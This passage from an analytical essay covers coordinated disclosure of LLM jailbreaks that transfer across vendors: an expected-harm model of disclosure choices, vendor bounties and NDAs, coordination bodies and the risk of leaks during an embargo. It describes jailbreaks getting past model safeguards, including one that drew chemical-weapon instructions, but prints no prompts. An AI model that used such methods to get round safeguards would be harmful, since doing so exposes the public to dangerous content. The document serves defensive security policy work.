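More than half of the total comes from C, whose model is barely better than what anyone can already use.

If the finder tells only A and never publishes, B doesn't learn of the jailbreak and its model stays vulnerable. An attacker who has had the method from the start gains 7 × 6 + 173 × 4 = 734. If there is a 30% chance that she has it, her expected gain is 0.3 × 734, or about 220.

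If the finder tells all three vendors and never publishes, the models become safe on the same dates as under immediate publication, so attackers' expected gain is 0.3 × 284, or about 85. If she instead publishes after a 30-day embargo, attackers certainly gain 150 from C's model afterwards, plus 134 during the embargo if they already have the method. If there is a 10% chance that they have it, their expected gain is about 163.

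| Finder's choice | Gain if attackers have the method from the start | Expected gain at a 30% chance | Expected gain at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish immediately | 284 | 284 | 284 |
| Tell A only, never publish | 734 | 220 | 73 |
| Tell all three, never publish | 284 | 85 | 28 |
| Tell all three, publish after 30 days | 284 | 190 | 163 |

A lower chance of attackers finding the method is reasonable for the embargo because they have only one month to do so, not six. If every row uses the same chance, the order of the last three choices can change. Telling only A is then better than the embargo at 10% and worse at 30%.

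Telling only A does as much harm as publishing immediately when 734p = 284, or p = 0.387, where p is the chance that attackers have the method. Above about 39%, publishing would do less harm, because the method transfers to B and telling only A leaves B exposed for six months. A private report is therefore not always the cautious choice, contrary to the usual intuition.

### Changing the assumptions

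Telling all three vendors and never publishing comes out best in the table partly because publication brings no benefit in this example. Suppose instead that public pressure gets C to fix its model d days after the embargo ends. The total for the embargo is then 134p + d, compared with 284p for permanent silence, so publication is better if

d < 150p

If there is a 30% chance that attackers have the method, C would have to act within 45 days of publication, or within 15 days if the chance is 10%. If C's model is open-weight, publication can't pass this test however quickly C responds, because of the copies already downloaded.

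The threat of publication may be enough to speed up a fix. Landolt and colleagues describe an economic model by Arora and others in which a disclosure deadline makes a software vendor patch sooner. If the deadline got C to finish within the 30-day embargo, the expected gain at a 30% chance would drop from 190 to 40, less than half of the 85 for permanent silence. The deadline works only if C believes the finder will publish.

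Publication can also reach a vendor that nobody told. Suppose there is also a vendor D, whose model is worth 9 and would take 14 days to fix, and the finder never tested that model. If she tells A, B and C and never publishes, an attacker with the method moves to D's model after a week and stays there. At a 30% chance, the attacker's expected gain is then 272, compared with 253 for the 30-day embargo and 291 for immediate publication. Permanent silence, which was clearly the best option without D, is now worse than the embargo. At a 10% chance, silence is still better, with an expected gain of 91 compared with 222 for the embargo. The two are equal at about 27%.

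*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models open-weight releases, likewise includes the share of defenders covered and the attackers' ability to find substitutes. Coverage is the easier of the two for a finder to improve. Telling D privately would lower the expected gain to 87 at a 30% chance, far less than under any option that involves publication.

The example also assumes that private reports work as well as public ones. If B ignored private reports but fixed its model 30 days after publication, the embargo would delay B's repair by a month. Immediate publication would then be better if the chance that attackers had the method was above about 33%. A finder who gets no reply from an important vendor therefore has a reason to shorten the embargo, though she should first try another contact.

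Other changes favour secrecy. In the table, attackers who have the method are assumed to have got it on the first day. If they found it on day 90 instead, the figure at a 30% chance would fall from 220 to 108 for telling only A, and from 85 to 27 for telling all three and never publishing.

More importantly, the table treats attackers as a single group that either has the method or doesn't. A secret jailbreak may be known to only one gang, while a published one is available to everybody. If the gang could do only a fifth of the harm that all attackers together could do, the harm from telling only A would be at most 147, even if the gang certainly had the jailbreak. That is about half the harm from immediate publication. The 39% threshold therefore applies to the chance that a group has the jailbreak multiplied by that group's share of the possible harm. This product may be above the threshold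 for a jailbreak that circulates widely in forums, but it is probably far below it for one that took months of specialist work to find.

The sums also leave out what defenders learn for later models. If publishing a new class of attack leads vendors to build a better kind of monitoring, as the Boundary Point researchers hoped, the benefit could outlast the 180 days and outweigh a difference of 100 or 200 points. Publishing a slight variation on a known prompt would rarely have that effect. A finder who counts this benefit should therefore be able to name something vendors could learn from publication but not from a private report.

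## Reporting to one vendor, and who stays exposed

In the worked example, when the finder told only vendor A, about 94% of what attackers could gain came after A had fixed its own model. A finder can unintentionally leave other vendors uninformed because each vendor's reporting route leads only to that vendor. OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay for some jailbreaks, also require her to first sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which restricts what she may tell anyone else.

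### Finding a channel

She first has to find someone at the vendor who accepts such reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined how 264 companies that sell AI products handle reports of flaws. They took the companies from lists in nine product categories by the market research firm Gartner. To find each company's policy, they checked bounty platforms, the standard file where websites give a security contact, and search engines. They found policies for 168 companies, and the other 96 had no public reporting channel.

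Piao and colleagues sorted the companies by how they treat flaws specific to AI:

- 46 clarify proactively which AI flaws they want to hear about, or at least where to send them.
- 115 accept reports of flaws but are silent about AI.
- 103 are restrictive, meaning that they turn AI reports away or have no channel at all.

Even among the 46, not all accept jailbreak reports. Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks, and eight of those excluded them, while all nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports about it. The researchers placed Google among the companies most supportive of AI reports, although it rejects jailbreak reports. Their data end in August 2025, and many of the 264 companies build products on other firms' models, so the counts describe the wider industry better than they do today's leading vendors.

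The best account of the leading vendors is by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who wrote in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (as xAI is now called) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google directs people to the reporting tools inside its products, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the thumbs-down button under an answer and a legal complaint form. The button brought no acknowledgement, and Google warns on the form that it may take no action. Neither tool had a place to describe the method used to get the answer.

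The vendors whose models did best in FAR.AI's July tests are therefore the easiest to report to. Suppose a finder develops a jailbreak on Grok and then sees that it also works on a Claude model. She can easily report it to Anthropic, but SpaceXAI, whose model is easier to break, may never learn of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic also keep jailbreaks out of their general bounties. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* quotes OpenAI as saying that jailbreaks are out of scope for its public safety bounty, although it sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix, which few jailbreaks have. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty but gives an email address for them. (Its older disclosure policy gives a different address, so a finder should use the newer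 one.)

### Admission and the agreement

The table compares the routes that accept jailbreaks.

| Route | Jailbreaks it covers | Who may report | Highest payment | May she tell other vendors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Universal, on biological questions | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | NDA, with no stated exception |
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal, on biological questions | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent |
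| Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 | Cyber | Anyone | None | Yes |
| Anthropic's email address | Any | Anyone | None stated | Probably, but the promise concerns software flaws |

OpenAI (2026) turned its biological bounty into an ongoing private programme in July and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. In late October the programme page still listed only GPT-5.6 as in scope, though OpenAI tells participants about later changes. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a similar arrangement on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies. Participants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with its live classifiers, and a set of harmful biological questions to try on it.

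Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but on their own pages both companies ask only for biological jailbreaks. Someone whose method works on chemical requests but fails against the stronger biological classifiers may therefore not qualify for payment from either programme.

While her application is pending, she has signed nothing and can still tell other vendors, but that changes once she signs. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* placed every prompt, answer, finding and communication under the NDA. The July page mentions an NDA without describing its scope. Anthropic lets participants say that its programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need express consent to disclose any jailbreak outside it, even one already fixed.

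Anthropic may use, store, share or publish participants' submissions indefinitely for purposes such as safety research, so it can warn other affected vendors when the finder can't. But the published terms don't require it to, and it may not know that the jailbreak works on other companies' models unless the finder tells it or it tests those models.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the legal position unclear, so a cautious person will treat either NDA as a ban on reporting the same jailbreak to a second vendor. That caution may cost her money, since a jailbreak that defeats both companies' flagship models could in principle earn $85,000.

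By contrast, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it separately to each organisation. Anthropic also promises there never to restrict reports about similar flaws in other companies' services, and repeated the promise in its May 2026 bounty policy. Both policies are mainly about software, however, and both ask finders not to tell third parties about a flaw until Anthropic gives written permission. With software, finders can report to other companies and still keep Anthropic's flaw confidential, because a bug in Anthropic's website and a similar bug in OpenAI's are separate flaws. But a jailbreak that transfers is one piece of text that breaks both companies' models, so a finder cannot report it to OpenAI without revealing what also works on Claude.

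### The programme for Claude Fable 5

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic opened a different kind of channel, an unpaid program on HackerOne where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can take part without an NDA and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic explicitly allows participants to report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors.

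*Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, in The Decoder, also reports that Anthropic was setting up a team to watch its jailbreak reporting channels around the clock and had promised to share jailbreaks quickly with the US government. Officials could pass the warnings on, but they would need to know which other models each jailbreak affects.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber and biological jailbreaks differently because of outside pressure rather than the risks. After the Fable 5 shutdown, the company needed to show it had a credible process. This is plausible, but Anthropic could reply that biological jailbreaks justify more caution because a leaked one might contribute to deaths before anyone blocked it. That would support keeping the prompt from the public for longer, but it would not explain why a participant needs permission to warn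 OpenAI about a prompt that also works on OpenAI's model.

### Grading and the fix

Once the vendor has the report, it decides how serious the jailbreak is. For the GPT-5.5 bounty, OpenAI wanted a single prompt that could get answers to all five of its biological questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. It could choose to pay smaller amounts for partial successes. Anthropic judges the answers against an internal rubric and pays more for more detailed and accurate ones.

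Both methods measure the jailbreak only on the vendor's own model. If a prompt gets answers to two of the five questions on GPT-5.6, OpenAI might reasonably treat it as a minor finding. But the same prompt could get answers to all five on a less protected model, and the finder may now be unable to alert that model's vendor. The low grade would then not reflect the prompt's most dangerous use.

Outside experts have little influence over what a vendor does after they report a jailbreak. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several vendors before release, and he knows people at others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that, even so, vendors listen but dispute the severity of findings, decide for themselves when to make repairs and do not guarantee that they will act.

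If the vendor does act, the fix protects its own users. An attacker blocked by the new classifier can still try the same prompt on another company's model, and that company has no reason to look for it. This is a waste, since one working example may be all that company needs to train its own classifier.

The last step is for the researcher to get Anthropic's permission to disclose the jailbreak. A traditional embargo would end after a few months, but Anthropic's biological bounty still binds her after the fix, and its published terms give no end date. If Anthropic declines her request or never answers it, the other vendors stay uninformed for as long as she keeps to the agreement.

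### How vendors received Barton-Cooper's reports

Barton-Cooper began reporting his template in September 2025 to the vendors he could find a way to reach. He and Gleave found that official addresses were often not enough to get attention and that they had to go to people they knew on the right teams, but most finders have no such contacts.

The report to xAI that received only an automated reply went to the safety address that the company's bounty page listed for problems with its models. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon.

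Barton-Cooper found that newer Grok models resisted the template far better than Grok 4 had, and that a biological-risk flag often appeared in the visible reasoning just before the model refused a biological request. He could infer that xAI had probably strengthened its safeguards, but he could not tell whether it had read his report. The company might have trained on his template, or on a similar prompt that another jailbreaker had developed independently and published. It might also have improved its biological safeguards without seeing either.

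The flag suggests a general safeguard rather than a patch for one prompt, but it doesn't rule out his report as a cause, since a report like his could have led xAI to build that safeguard. FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 show that the improvement was not broad enough to stop other attacks. To distinguish between the explanations, he would have needed a second template that worked equally well on Grok 4 and that nobody had reported or published. If the later models had blocked only the reported template, his report would have been a likely cause.

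A short reply from xAI would have been more useful than any of this investigation. The company could have confirmed which models it had fixed, when, and whether it had tested variants. Without a reply, a finder who plans to warn other vendors only after the first has made its fix can't tell when to warn them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's own records of a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. They offer no evidence that this was xAI's reason, and an overworked or badly organised safety team would produce the same silence. Ignoring reports is also legally risky, because the finder keeps a dated copy of what she sent.

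### Do the vendors' reasons hold when a jailbreak transfers?

The main argument for an NDA is that it prevents harm before the vendor fixes the jailbreak. An NDA also protects material that could help attackers long after the fix, such as the test questions and the details of how the classifiers work.

Transfer strengthens the argument for keeping a jailbreak from the public but undermines the argument for keeping it from other vendors. A jailbreak that works on several models should stay out of public view until the slowest important vendor has had time to act, which may be well after the first vendor's fix. Secrecy about a "resolved" jailbreak can therefore be sensible, but it protects other vendors' users only if someone has told those vendors. If an NDA keeps the jailbreak from them too, they get no head start over an attacker who finds it independently.

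Vendors also have a commercial reason not to want rivals to receive such reports, since a competitor could learn from them how to break the vendor's product. The finder can mostly avoid this by sending vendor B the prompt and the results on B's own model without mentioning vendor A. B might guess that the prompt works on other vendors' models, but it could test that with any jailbreak.

A second argument is that paying for jailbreaks produces careful work. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has argued that without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Payment, free model access and a fixed set of questions all make serious testing easier, but a vendor can offer these without requiring permanent silence. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA for the privilege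 of telling an organisation what is wrong with it, especially without a guarantee of payment. Some users of the technology forum Hacker News raised similar objections when OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty. One wrote that the work was in their area but that an NDA was a lot to ask. A few forum comments can't show how many capable people stay away from bounties because of NDAs.

A bounty also encourages careful work only on the vendor's own model. Neither biological programme advertises a payment for testing which other companies' models a jailbreak defeats, although someone would need to know this to warn those companies. A finder who does this testing before reporting spends time on it and, since Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks, risks losing the reward if somebody else submits the method first.

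OpenAI's payment increases since August have been for software flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that base payments for critical flaws in its main products now reach $30,000, or $100,000 for exceptional ones. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* repeats an example from OpenAI in which a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would earn $51,577. That is slightly more than OpenAI offers for a universal biological jailbreak of its model.

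Vendors that exclude jailbreaks often argue that a model's behaviour isn't a discrete bug. In the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, Google says a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent fully. OpenAI says it cannot fix some model problems directly, and Meta mentions problems that people cannot reproduce consistently.

The session argument works for a user who makes a chatbot swear, but not for one who gets help with a weapon, because the victims are other people. The point about fixes is partly right, since vendors cannot remove the shared abilities that plain-language attacks rely on, but a vendor can block most uses of a particular method, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report. A finder can answer the reproducibility objection with trial counts, and success on several companies' models is good evidence that the first result wasn't a fluke.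 At most, these objections justify keeping jailbreaks out of a bounty designed for software, not having no address for reporting them.

Vendors can also object that open intake brings in many weak reports. Clubic reports that the widely used open-source program curl ended its bounty in January 2026 because of a growing number of unreliable reports, including AI-generated ones. Telling every vendor about every jailbreak would add to this load, because each company would receive jailbreaks made on its competitors' models, many of which would fail on its own. At the 15–50% transfer rates from Gray Swan's competitions, a vendor would have to try two to seven such jailbreaks, on average, to find one that works.

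But trying a jailbreak usually takes less work than checking a claimed software flaw. A vendor can run the prompt automatically on a fixed set of requests and pass only the successes to its staff. It can also reject reports that lack a model version and trial counts. OpenAI already pays a 15% bonus for reproducible demonstrations of software flaws. Multi-turn attacks are harder to check this way. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 is a practical test of open intake. If Anthropic published how many reports it receives and how many it can reproduce, other vendors could better judge how much work open intake takes.

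### What to settle before signing

A finder has the most bargaining power before she submits anything, because the vendor wants the jailbreak and she is not yet bound. She should first ask for the full agreement, since the programme pages only summarise it. She should check whether it covers the jailbreak itself or just her dealings with the programme, and ask whether it covers work she did before joining and versions she later adapts to other companies' models. A dated record of her earlier tests will help if anyone disputes what she did before joining.

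The most important term is the researcher's right to notify other affected vendors from the day she submits her report. If that right began only after the first vendor's fix, the others would be left exposed while the jailbreak is newest to them. She can offer to share the jailbreak with them in confidence and to leave out the first vendor's name, results and test questions. If the first vendor is Anthropic, she can point out that its own disclosure policy asks for separate reports to each affected organisation.

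She should ask for the same right to tell governments. A public testing body such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute can run the more dangerous tests, and may get an answer from a vendor that ignores researchers it doesn't know. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want vendors to write both exceptions into their standard agreements. Under their proposal, full prompts and harmful answers would stay confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the vendor has fixed the problem or a reasonable period has passed.

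The agreement also needs an end date that does not depend on the vendor's consent, such as the date of the fix or 90 days after submission, whichever comes first. A clause that runs until the vendor declares the problem fixed is much weaker, because the vendor may never do so. She could still wait past the end date if another vendor needed more time. She should also ask what happens if the vendor rejects her report, since it makes little sense for a company to call a jailbreak unimportant and still forbid her to mention it.

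If the vendor refuses these terms, she can decline to sign the NDA and instead send the jailbreak through a channel that doesn't require one, if there is one. She would give up a possible $35,000 or $50,000, a real sacrifice for someone working alone. The vendor could still protect its users just as quickly, and she could write to the other affected companies the same day.

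## Reporting to several vendors at once

When a finder reports a jailbreak to several companies, each of them depends on the others to keep it confidential. If one company leaks the details or publishes early, the rest lose the chance to respond before attackers learn of it. Software companies have dealt with this problem for decades, and most routes for reporting a jailbreak to several vendors borrow from their methods.

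### How software companies coordinate

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, describes the usual practice in *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). Someone works out which products have the flaw and privately gives their vendors enough detail to reproduce it. The parties agree on a publication date, each vendor prepares and tests a fix, and they all publish together. An intermediary, which FIRST calls a coordinator, can identify the vendors, pass on messages and give a technical opinion when a finder and a vendor disagree. If several coordinators get involved, FIRST recommends that they choose one to lead.

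Many of the guidelines respond to particular failures. A finder may tell one vendor and miss others with the same flaw, and that vendor may keep the information to itself for competitive advantage. FIRST advises the finder or the first vendor to bring in a coordinator. A finder may also publish before anyone has a fix, sometimes because vendors don't answer or because more of them are vulnerable than she can handle alone. Unwillingness to coordinate seems to be a smaller problem. FIRST cites a survey of about 400 researchers in which 92% followed some form of coordinated disclosure and only 4% went straight to full publication.

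The 2008 flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns website names into numerical addresses, tested this process on many vendors at once. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky had found a very effective way to plant false addresses in the servers that answer these lookups, so an attacker could redirect web traffic and email. CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) attributes the flaw to weaknesses in both the protocol and common DNS software.

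Most of the coordination went well. For example, vendor records from CERT/CC (2008) show that the security company Check Point learned of the flaw on 5 May, about nine weeks before publication on 8 July. According to US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team at the time, the makers of DNS software agreed on one countermeasure, sending each query from a randomly chosen port to make false answers harder to pass off as real. One DNS program had done this since 1999. Because the countermeasure was old and general, the patches probably revealed little about the new attack.

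Kaminsky held back the technical details to give operators time to install the patches, but this made the warning harder to believe. One participant in a mailing-list thread, quoted in Gilmore's *CERT VU#800113 Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008), called the claim very weak and asked what was really new. About two weeks after publication, the security firm Matasano accidentally leaked many of the details on its blog, according to a McAfee post reproduced by JVN (2008), a Japanese vulnerability database. The patches were available by then, so the leak mainly endangered operators who had not installed them.

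Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in the processors of most modern computers, led to complaints about who had received advance warning. Google's Project Zero, whose researchers had found the flaws, set the embargo after consulting the affected firms. SecurityWeek reports that Project Zero extended the embargo well beyond its usual 90 days because the flaws and their fixes were complex. None of the companies told US-CERT or CERT/CC, which learned of the flaws from the public announcement in January 2018. That announcement came six days before the agreed date, after outsiders had noticed unusual changes to Linux, an operating system whose developers work in public, and the press had begun to speculate.

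At a Senate hearing that July, Art Manion of CERT/CC called the response "reasonably successful" but said it could have included more vendors and the federal government, according to MeriTalk. Senator John Thune objected that the Chinese company Huawei had received the warning before the public, though he conceded that this was perhaps necessary. He also told reporters that the late and missing notifications were "a big mistake", CyberScoop reports. A finder whose jailbreak works on both American and Chinese models could face the same objection. But if she leaves out a vendor because of its government, attackers anywhere can keep using the jailbreak on that vendor's model.

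### The routes open to a finder of jailbreaks

The simplest route is for the person who found the jailbreak to write to every affected vendor herself. Anyone can do this, and she controls who learns of the jailbreak and what she publishes, unless she has signed confidentiality terms that prevent it. The main drawback is the time it takes. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. She then has to keep the vendors' schedules aligned. If every party deals directly with every other, six parties have 15 pairs to coordinate and 31 parties have 465. With a coordinator, each party needs only one contact.

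Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs **CERT/CC**, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors it. Anyone may report a flaw in any vendor's system to it, anonymously if they wish. CERT/CC contacts the vendors, sets an embargo and publishes a note, but it doesn't pay finders.

The CERT Coordination Center's April 2025 note on the two jailbreaks that affected several vendors describes the idea behind each one in a few sentences and prints no prompts. The note shows that even an experienced coordinator can have trouble covering every affected vendor. Microsoft's Copilot is among the eight affected services, but the list of seven notified vendors has no entry for Microsoft. The list includes a statement only from DeepSeek, so readers can't tell which of the others made changes.

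Three months earlier, CERT/CC had published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), about a jailbreak of a single product. Cullen, who wrote both notes, included a reply in the earlier one from OpenAI, which thanked the finder and promised to keep working on safety. OpenAI may have felt less pressure to answer when seven other companies had the same problem, but two cases are too few to show this.

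**FLARE-AI** is an open-source reporting tool that a group of academic and industry researchers released in July 2026. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between seven and 53 fields. They also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

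FLARE-AI has up to 30 fields, six of them required. It suggests recipients based on the models the finder names, and she chooses among them. The list can include developers, government agencies and public databases of AI incidents, so she should check it carefully before sending an unfixed jailbreak. She can also download the report and send it herself. By default the system stores nothing centrally, which avoids creating a collection of unfixed jailbreaks for attackers to steal.

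One option is to report through VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to manage its cases. CERT/CC staff review each report and, if they think it warrants coordination, contact the affected vendors, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue a CVE number, the standard identifier for a software flaw, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same problem.

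At its release, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues had consulted people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Cohere, NVIDIA and Hugging Face, but nobody from xAI or the Chinese developers. The form could therefore save a finder a lot of typing without solving her hardest problem, getting an answer from vendors that ignore reports. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

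The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that wrote the jailbreak rating framework, has also brokered an agreement for its members to share information about flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among those covered. When the Forum announced the agreement in 2025, its other members were Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, so xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers were not covered.

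An independent finder isn't a party to the agreement either. She can ask a member to pass her report on, but she can't easily check whether it does. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel. The channel also leaves out several vendors whose models were easiest to jailbreak in the tests of verse and of Barton-Cooper's template.

**0DIN.** Mozilla's 0DIN accepts reports about any vendor's models and calls its programme a bug bounty, so a finder may be paid without joining each vendor's programme. In Longpre and colleagues' survey, it coordinates with other organisations and allows public disclosure, but does not accept anonymous reports. 0DIN waited about nine months after the disclosure date to publish a jailbreak that affected 18 models, much longer than CERT/CC's embargo in 2025. Before submitting a report, a finder should ask 0DIN which vendors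 it will tell, and whether any paying customers will see the report before those vendors have fixed the flaw.

| Route | Who may submit | Who learns of the jailbreak | Who pays | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct notice | Anyone | The vendors she contacts | The finder, in time | Whatever she decides, within any terms she accepts |
| CERT/CC | Anyone | Vendors that CERT/CC contacts | CISA sponsors the service; no bounty | A note with the general idea, affected services and vendor replies |
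| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Recipients she selects, if delivery to them works | Free to use; no bounty | Nothing by FLARE-AI itself, though recipients may publish |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Other members | Member companies | No routine reports on individual jailbreaks |
| 0DIN | Anyone who gives their identity | Affected vendors | 0DIN offers bounties | A record of the jailbreak and the models affected |

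The US government also opened a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July 2026, but it is a poor fit for jailbreaks. The order that created it, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs it to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. The White House's announcement (2026) does not mention jailbreaks. Carnegie Mellon University suggests that FLARE-AI and CERT/CC could become links in this system, so the government might extend it later.

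### Proposals for a central body

Several groups think that AI needs a dedicated organisation for this work. In 2024, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed adapting coordinated disclosure to AI flaws in general, including biased or unreliable behaviour, with an independent panel to settle disputes over whether something is a flaw. Such a panel could have helped when DeepSeek, in its reply to CERT/CC, accepted that the behaviour was a jailbreak but denied that it was a vulnerability.

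Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a 2025 paper by 34 researchers that proposes an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. Their main reason for the Center is that flaws can transfer between models, so a report to one developer leaves other affected firms uninformed. The Center would send reports to developers, companies that host models, app makers and government agencies, and to the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of that delay and handle vendors' requests for more time. Longpre and Appel also want reports to state how often the bad output appears, which would help vendors compare results across models.

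The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed in August 2026 would do more of the work itself. It would check the identity of people who submit jailbreaks, grade each jailbreak on a standard scale, and notify all affected vendors and relevant governments at the same time under a limited embargo. It would also host shared data for training classifiers. After the embargo, it would help finders publish and pay them from a fund supplied by the vendors. Its public statistics would include how long each model's vendor took to make a fix, so slow vendors would no longer go unnoticed.

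These proposals differ in how much control they give the central body. FLARE-AI, which several of the same researchers built after the 2025 paper, lets the finder choose every recipient and keeps no copy of the report. This protects her independence and limits what a thief could steal, but nobody checks whether she has chosen the right vendors. A clearing house could choose vendors better and follow up with those that don't reply. However, it would have to store working jailbreaks securely, and its identity checks might discourage people who now report anonymously.

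If vendors pay for the clearing house, they might press it to grade their own flaws leniently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's public statistics would make this easier to detect, and a government or charity could pay part of the cost. Voluntary participation is a harder problem, because a central body can warn a vendor that ignores reports but can't make it repair its model. Even if the least cooperative companies stayed out, the clearing house would save other vendors and finders a lot of duplicated effort.

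Under all of these proposals, someone still has to find out which models are affected. An individual who tests a new jailbreak on many models risks account bans, but a central body could run the tests with the vendors' permission. That may be the most useful service it could offer, because a finder would then only need to show that her jailbreak works on one model.

### How much does each extra recipient add to the risk of a leak?

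If each party has an independent probability p of leaking during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak among n parties is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each party has a 2% chance of leaking, telling five parties gives about a 10% chance of a leak, and telling 30 gives about 45%. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* makes the same calculation with a 0.1% risk per party, which gives about a 63% chance of a leak among 1,000 parties. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about the Log4j flaws and thinks it missed more than a few. At 0.1% each, the chance of at least one leak among those notified would be 81%.

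The length of the embargo matters too. The last column below assumes that each party has a 2% risk in every 30-day period.

| Parties told | 0.1% risk per party | 2% risk per party | 2% per 30 days, for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 18% | 45% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 45% | 84% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% | 99.8% |

Under this assumption, telling ten parties for 90 days is as risky as telling 30 parties for 30 days. CERT/CC considers shortening the embargo a more reliable way to reduce leaks than shortening the list of recipients, because a coordinator often has to include every affected vendor. It also warns that a rushed fix may be incomplete or wrong.

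Nobody knows how likely each party is to leak a jailbreak. The risk surely varies, since a large vendor may show the prompt to dozens of employees and contractors, while a small one may show it to two people but store it carelessly. A jailbreak may also leak more easily than a software flaw, because the whole attack can fit in one message that anyone can copy. Leaks are not always independent, because one person's careless post may lead others to confirm it.

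Warning vendors may still be worthwhile even if it creates a 10% chance of a leak. In the earlier example with an untested vendor D, where attackers had a 30% chance of already having the method, telling D reduced their expected gain by 185 points, from 272 to 87. Suppose D had a 2% chance of leaking the method on the first day. A leak would raise attackers' expected gain from 87 to 291, so the risk adds about 4 points (2% of 204). This is far less than the 185-point reduction, so telling D is clearly worthwhile.

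The same calculation comes out against telling vendor C, which did not fix its model within the 180 days. Telling C also means a loss of about 4 points, with no gain in that period. But the finder can't know in advance that C will do nothing, and her report may be the only reason it would act. She should leave out recipients that have nothing to fix or no means of fixing it, and otherwise accept some risk of a leak.

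### Telling people in stages

The researcher can lower the risk further by giving different parties different information at different times. CERT/CC recommends first telling the companies that write a patch, and later those that only install it. Jailbreaks have no single patch, so it is better to order vendors by how much attackers could gain from their models. The vendors of the most capable affected models should be told first, together with any government body that will help test those models. Vendors whose models add little to what attackers can already do can be told a short time later.

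The finder can leave the prompt out of her first message to a vendor. The message can name the affected model, describe the kind of harm and the success rate, and ask for a secure contact and agreement to the embargo. Under CERT/CC's guidance on adding vendors to an existing embargo, a newcomer should accept the current terms and may then propose a change, which the existing parties can reject. A vendor that wants a six-month embargo therefore can't hold up the others by joining late. If it refuses the terms, the finder can leave it out, but its users then stay exposed.

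Staging gives vendors in the later group less time, and they may reasonably complain of unfair treatment. CERT/CC points out that it is hard to justify telling one service provider and not another. It also says that past some level of complexity, a leak becomes so likely that the parties might as well publish. Two groups notified a week or two apart are probably enough for most jailbreaks.

Companies that host open-weight models usually belong in the later group. They resemble what FIRST calls downstream vendors, which build on a product that another company supplies. A popular model may have dozens of hosts, so sending the working prompt to all of them would considerably raise the risk of a leak. The developer or coordinator could instead send most hosts a trained classifier to run in front of the model, and send the prompt only to a few large hosts. Someone could probe the classifier to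 learn what it blocks, but that takes more work than copying a prompt.

A hub where people download models, such as Hugging Face, can help the coordinator reach a model's developer, and it can post a warning on the model's page once the embargo ends. People running private copies, some of whom may be attackers, will hear of the jailbreak only then.

### Vendors that don't answer

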